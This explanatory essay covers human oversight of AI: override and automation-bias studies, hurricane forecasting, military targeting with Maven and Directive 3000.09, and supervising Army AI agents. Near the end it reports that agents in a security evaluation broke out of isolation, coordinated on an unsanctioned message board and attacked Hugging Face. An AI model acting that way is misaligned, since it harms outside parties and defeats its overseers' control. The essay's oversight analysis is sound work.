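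Mishra, Holstein and colleagues measured *r* and *f* directly in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall assessment, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. Half of each group received written explanations.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted (*r*) | Wrong advice overridden (*f*) | Team accuracy |
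|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy, shown in the last column, rises down the table and is highest with the fullest display, but the AI alone would have scored higher, at 75 percent. To beat it, participants had to be more than three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. They were about 1.4 times as likely with the simplest display and 1.6 times as likely with the fullest.

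The separate assessments were most clearly harmful when they agreed. Seeing the agreement reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5 to 25 percent, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Both assessments came from the same model, so each only weakly confirmed the other. Showing participants that the assessments conflicted had almost no effect.

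Explanations on their own had somewhat better results. They significantly improved accuracy, and overrides fell by an amount small enough to be chance. If the AI is better than the person, anything that gets the person to follow it more often will help. This may also be why the 2026 meta-analysis links explanations to greater augmentation.

### Making wrong advice easier to catch

An explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, but to catch an error, a person usually needs something to check the answer against. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and skeptical people may be more likely to look at evidence.

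Feedback is another way to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case. Synergy was +0.30 when explanations came with such feedback and −0.31 when they came without it. The positive figure is uncertain because its range includes zero, and no experiment had varied only the feedback. Still, people seem unlikely to discover an AI's weak spots if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

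The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. A confidence score helps only if people act on it and it is lower when the AI is wrong. The score can also be used to divide the work, with the AI handling high-confidence cases and people handling the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows that people can still overtrust the AI under this arrangement. On 122 low-confidence questions that the researchers passed to people, participants who saw AI suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

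Designers can also ask for the person's own judgment before revealing the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), cognitive forcing reduces overtrust but increases undertrust. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports the same trade-off for an AI that plays devil's advocate. Under the accuracy condition, if the AI is 90 percent accurate, each percentage point lost from *r* must be offset by a gain of more than nine points in *f*.

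In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show that people tend to keep their first answer when an AI disagrees with it. Across ten datasets, people switched only 34 percent of the time when the AI disagreed and was right, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Undertrust did more harm than overtrust in these tasks because the AI was usually right.

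Berger and colleagues propose keeping the two judgments independent. The person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a second person decides if they disagree. This method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, because it followed the AI more often when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. It also needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining judgments that people had already made, so the method's performance in a working hospital is unknown.

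### Hurricane forecasting

The plan's example of people "above the loop" came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose hurricane forecasts are an unusually public test of synergy. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that NOAA's National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's AI model in its official forecasts in 2025. People therefore produce those forecasts with both AI and conventional models, and anyone can compare the results with the AI model's own forecasts.

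The AI alone predicts storm paths better than the official forecasts do. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* reports that it slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts for 12 to 72 hours ahead in 2025. The gap has since widened. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30 percent at five days, based on figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6 of that year. Those figures cover only part of the season and include no Atlantic hurricane, since the first one formed in October.

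The same thing happened with Isaias. Conventional models at first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

The National Weather Service still advises the public to focus on the official forecast, saying it is more skillful than any individual model. Recent figures show that this is wrong for storm tracks. For intensity, the official forecast and DeepMind's model performed about equally well in 2026, and both did worse than a formula that blends several models and corrects their known biases. Such a formula doesn't require anyone to decide which forecast to believe for each storm.

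Forecasters know things about the models that the models' output doesn't show. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains that the European weather center's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at intensity. A forecaster who knows this can use its track forecasts and ignore its wind speeds, which raises both *r* and *f*. People also seem to have stayed competitive with the models on storms that strengthen very quickly. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* says that its forecasts did particularly well in these cases, which are the hardest.

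Forecasters also make the forecast steadier. A model's predicted track may shift back and forth every six or 12 hours, while forecasters wait to see whether a shift is real before they move the official track very far. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

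The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, because officials who have ordered an evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later. Measured by average track error, that choice is only a loss. To find out whether the choice is worthwhile, researchers would have to compare the warnings and evacuations each forecast would have led to.

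## When a person is really in control

Effective control means that a person can notice that the AI is wrong and change the outcome in time. A hurricane forecaster who trusts the wrong model can correct the forecast at the next update, but an officer who approves the wrong air strike can't take it back. When errors are irreversible, average accuracy isn't enough, because it doesn't measure whether a person could have stopped a particular mistake.

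### In, on and above the loop

Engineers and officials often describe the human role by its place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and the person can intervene. A person above the loop oversees the system's output and directs the outcome, as hurricane forecasters do.

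Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches two of these terms to official categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves but can be stopped by an operator.

The terms describe where a person sits in the process, not how much control that person has. Suppose one officer is in the loop and must approve every strike, but gets only five seconds and a one-line summary for each. A second officer supervises a system that announces each target ten minutes ahead, shows its evidence and lets the officer stop the strike by pressing a button. The second officer is only on the loop, but has a far better chance of preventing a mistake.

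The Pentagon's definitions have the same quirk. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has no such time condition and requires only that an operator selected the target, even if in a hurry.

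Effective control depends on five things:

- information about the case beyond the AI's own recommendation
- time to check it before the action becomes irreversible
- the skill to recognize an error
- the authority to refuse
- a means of changing the outcome, such as an abort command that reaches the weapon

Experience, time and information can't substitute for one another. An experienced analyst with an hour per target will still miss an error if nothing in the file points to it.

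### Would the person notice?

A person who approves each of a military AI's actions is in control only if they would notice a wrong action and refuse it. People often defend military AI by citing the approval alone as evidence of control. But if the reviewer would approve the action either way, their approval identifies someone to hold responsible without affecting what happens.

This premise is measurable. It concerns *f*, the share of wrong advice that a person overrides, from the accuracy condition. If a system proposes *N* actions and a share *a* of them are right, then

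*wrong actions that go ahead = N(1 − a)(1 − f)*

If an AI makes 1,000 proposals and 95 percent are right, a reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors will still approve 30 wrong actions. A second reviewer who caught 40 percent of those would reduce the number to 18. But if both reviewers rely on the same outdated photograph, the second may catch almost none.

One reason *f* can be low is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 46 percent of those mammograms correctly,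 compared with 82 percent when the suggestion was right.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the same problem with newer AI. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent, even though they were free to ignore the advice.

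Attention is another weak point. People tend to become less vigilant during long periods of monitoring, and they also miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. This is a problem for anyone supervising a good AI system, because its errors become rarer as it improves.

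People may also lose skill when AI does the work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors there found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. The researchers didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it weakens the argument that a person can always take over when the AI fails.

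### Training, displays and workload

Training is the usual remedy, but general instruction about AI isn't enough. The doctors in Qazi's trial had all completed 20 hours of it. A little knowledge of AI may even increase overreliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Overreliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, while those who knew least were slightly averse to it. Practice on a system's actual mistakes, with feedback, seems more promising, and regular work without AI could help preserve skill.

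Cognitive forcing often does more harm than good when all errors count equally, because it also leads people to reject more right advice. But suppose the AI is 90 percent accurate and a wrongful strike does 50 times as much harm as wrongly holding back. Then catching wrong advice about a fifth of a percentage point more often is enough to make up for accepting right advice one point less often. A display that slows people down may therefore make sense for targeting but not for used-car pricing.

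Airport screening machines counter fading attention by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Reviewers of AI targets could receive false nominations in the same way, as long as the system removed them before anyone could act on them. This would give a direct estimate of *f*, which a high approval rate can't do because it is equally consistent with an excellent AI and an inattentive reviewer.

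A workload limit gives reviewers enough time for each proposal. If each proposal needs at least *m* minutes of review and *R* reviewers are on duty, the system may release no more than 60*R*/*m* proposals an hour. It holds the rest until reviewers have time for them, so commanders who want more speed must add reviewers.

### What the military has measured

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a National Academies committee for the Air Force Research Laboratory, already included many of these problems in its research agenda. The committee called for research on how people keep track of what an AI system is doing, how systems should explain themselves, how trust develops and how bias spreads between people and AI, as well as for better training and better measures of team performance. It expected that AI would be unable to handle many complex and novel situations alone for the foreseeable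 future. AI has become far more capable since then, but the questions about the people supervising it remain.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which began in 2019, studied pilots' trust in AI. In one set of flights, a pilot in the back seat of an L-29 training jet worked on a battle-management task while a safety pilot in front moved the controls as an AI directed. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physiological responses and gaze. Frequent glances outside to check the flying suggested distrust, while attention to the task suggested trust.

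This is a better measure than a questionnaire, because it records what pilots do. But a pilot who never looks up may be trusting a reliable system or neglecting a dangerous one. To tell these apart, researchers would have to make the AI fly badly at times and see whether pilots noticed.

The program later put AI in control of a modified F-16. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the plane carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour as it chased a crewed jet. The Air Force now wants its personnel to work with AI agents. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making them comfortable with this will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a risky goal, though, unless it matches how reliable the agents are.

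The Air Force tested AI on battle planning in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude said that in one experiment, AI produced ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. He added that the AI's plans weren't necessarily all viable.

Results from the third DASH experiment were much better. The Air Force reported that AI made recommendations up to 90 percent faster than people, and that 97 percent of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. This compares the best AI system with typical human performance, and the Air Force didn't say in its announcement who judged the options or whether the judges knew which came from a machine. To assess human control,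 it would be more useful to know how often operators rejected the 3 percent that were unsound. Commanders may soon face that task often, since *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software built to supply such options in the field.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary doesn't define the phrase, but the surrounding requirements give it practical content. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further instructions. Operators need training in its limits, an interface they can readily understand,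 and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023) when the current version came out. It also doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise the appropriate judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets.

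The directive exempts cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. Software that recommends targets to people therefore appears to fall largely outside it, even when those recommendations determine what a missile hits.

The text didn't change in 2025. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by September 3) and annual reviews after that. No revised version appears to be public. The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to effective control, but it sets no time limit for the correction, so correcting a system after its missile has landed would arguably satisfy the definition.

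Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later to warn that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked about targets recommended by decision-support software, which the directive largely omits. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would apply that standard to planning attacks as well, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't specify what that judgment would look like.

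### Maven and the Minab school

The US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 is the hardest case so far. US Central Command chose targets with the help of Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

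One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each. Officers may also have vetted some fixed sites before the war. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the review was real. Determining that would require records of how many people reviewed each target, what they saw and how often they refused approval.

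Kane and Chaudhry cite a book about Maven that reports a later pace of 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, twenty reviewers would have less than six minutes per target, and it would take a hundred reviewers to restore the earlier 29 minutes.

One strike in the Iran war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The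 Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Software can work as designed and still present an old record of a building that has since become a school. Palantir could therefore be right about its software even if the reviewers lacked the information they needed. They might have needed a recent photograph rather than another half hour with the same file. If someone did raise a warning and others ignored it, the failure was one of authority. Amodei's point about the final decision establishes where the person was in the process, but not whether that person could have recognized the school.

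### More delegation or more review

One argument for delegating more to AI is speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* that Pentagon leaders increasingly argue that whichever side senses, decides and acts faster will win. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) also lists shorter decision times among the effects of new military technology.

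The other part is human error. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall, now out of office, argued in July 2026 that machines can sometimes outperform human operators. After the 2024 flight, he had told the Associated Press that the AI could be trusted to decide whether to launch weapons.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former Army Ranger Ray Ramos recalls authorizing his platoon to fire during a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, but his men fired on the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have prevented this. He still opposes letting AI make the decision, because close combat requires judgments about intent and context that he believes it can't make.

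Ramos's story shows that a skilled person with full authority can fail for lack of good information. It doesn't show that AI would do worse. Experiments could test that by comparing error rates. His point about responsibility is stronger. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and no machine can take responsibility for a mistake that way.

Ramos and Kendall disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there are few civilians to mistake for combatants, and Kendall's experience is in air combat. Their disagreement about targets on the ground is harder to resolve.

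Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses included Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Their concern supports slower review, at least for targets that can wait.

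Many targeting decisions can wait for human review. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, but Directive 3000.09 already exempts supervised defenses of this kind from senior review. A strike on a building can usually wait an hour. Commanders may want to hit many buildings at once before the enemy can react, but more reviewers would partly solve that problem. With twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, each spending at least 30 minutes per target, up to 960 targets could be reviewed a day, close to Maven's reported pace at the start of the war.

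### One supervisor and many agents

Staffing is a harder problem when AI agents carry out long tasks. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, with a staff of nearly a dozen, to build agents for work on military networks. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, each with a defined role such as network analyst. The agents train in an isolated environment. People then check their work, retrain them and gradually let them operate in the Army's network.

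The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all of this work had a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the AI teams check in with human teams daily and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank also said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months.

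That speed makes thorough checking very difficult. Six months is about 125 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a reviewer needs more than 12 days to check what one agent produces in two. To keep up with one agent, the reviewer would have to check its work in 1.6 percent of the time a person would need to do it, or 0.16 percent with ten agents. Reviewers will have to rely on samples, summaries or other AI systems, so a human in the loop may approve work that nobody has read.

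Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can supervise. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

*fan-out = (time a machine can work unattended + time each check takes) ÷ time each check takes*

If an agent can work for 27 minutes before it needs a three-minute check, one person can supervise ten. But this calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how long an agent can safely work alone. It also assumes the supervisor can deal with the agents one at a time. A person who could handle ten separate failures will be overwhelmed if all ten agents fail at once.

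Agents can also act together in ways that are hard to detect by checking each one individually. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation group, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

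Eubank says that none of the Army's agents "have strayed to this point", and the command plans to relax their restrictions as they learn. A clean record is reassuring only if the people checking would have noticed a problem. Before the board lets an agent work alone, it could plant faulty work among the agents' results and count how much the human team catches. Directive 3000.09's testing requirements don't oblige the board to do this, because the directive exempts cyber capabilities.
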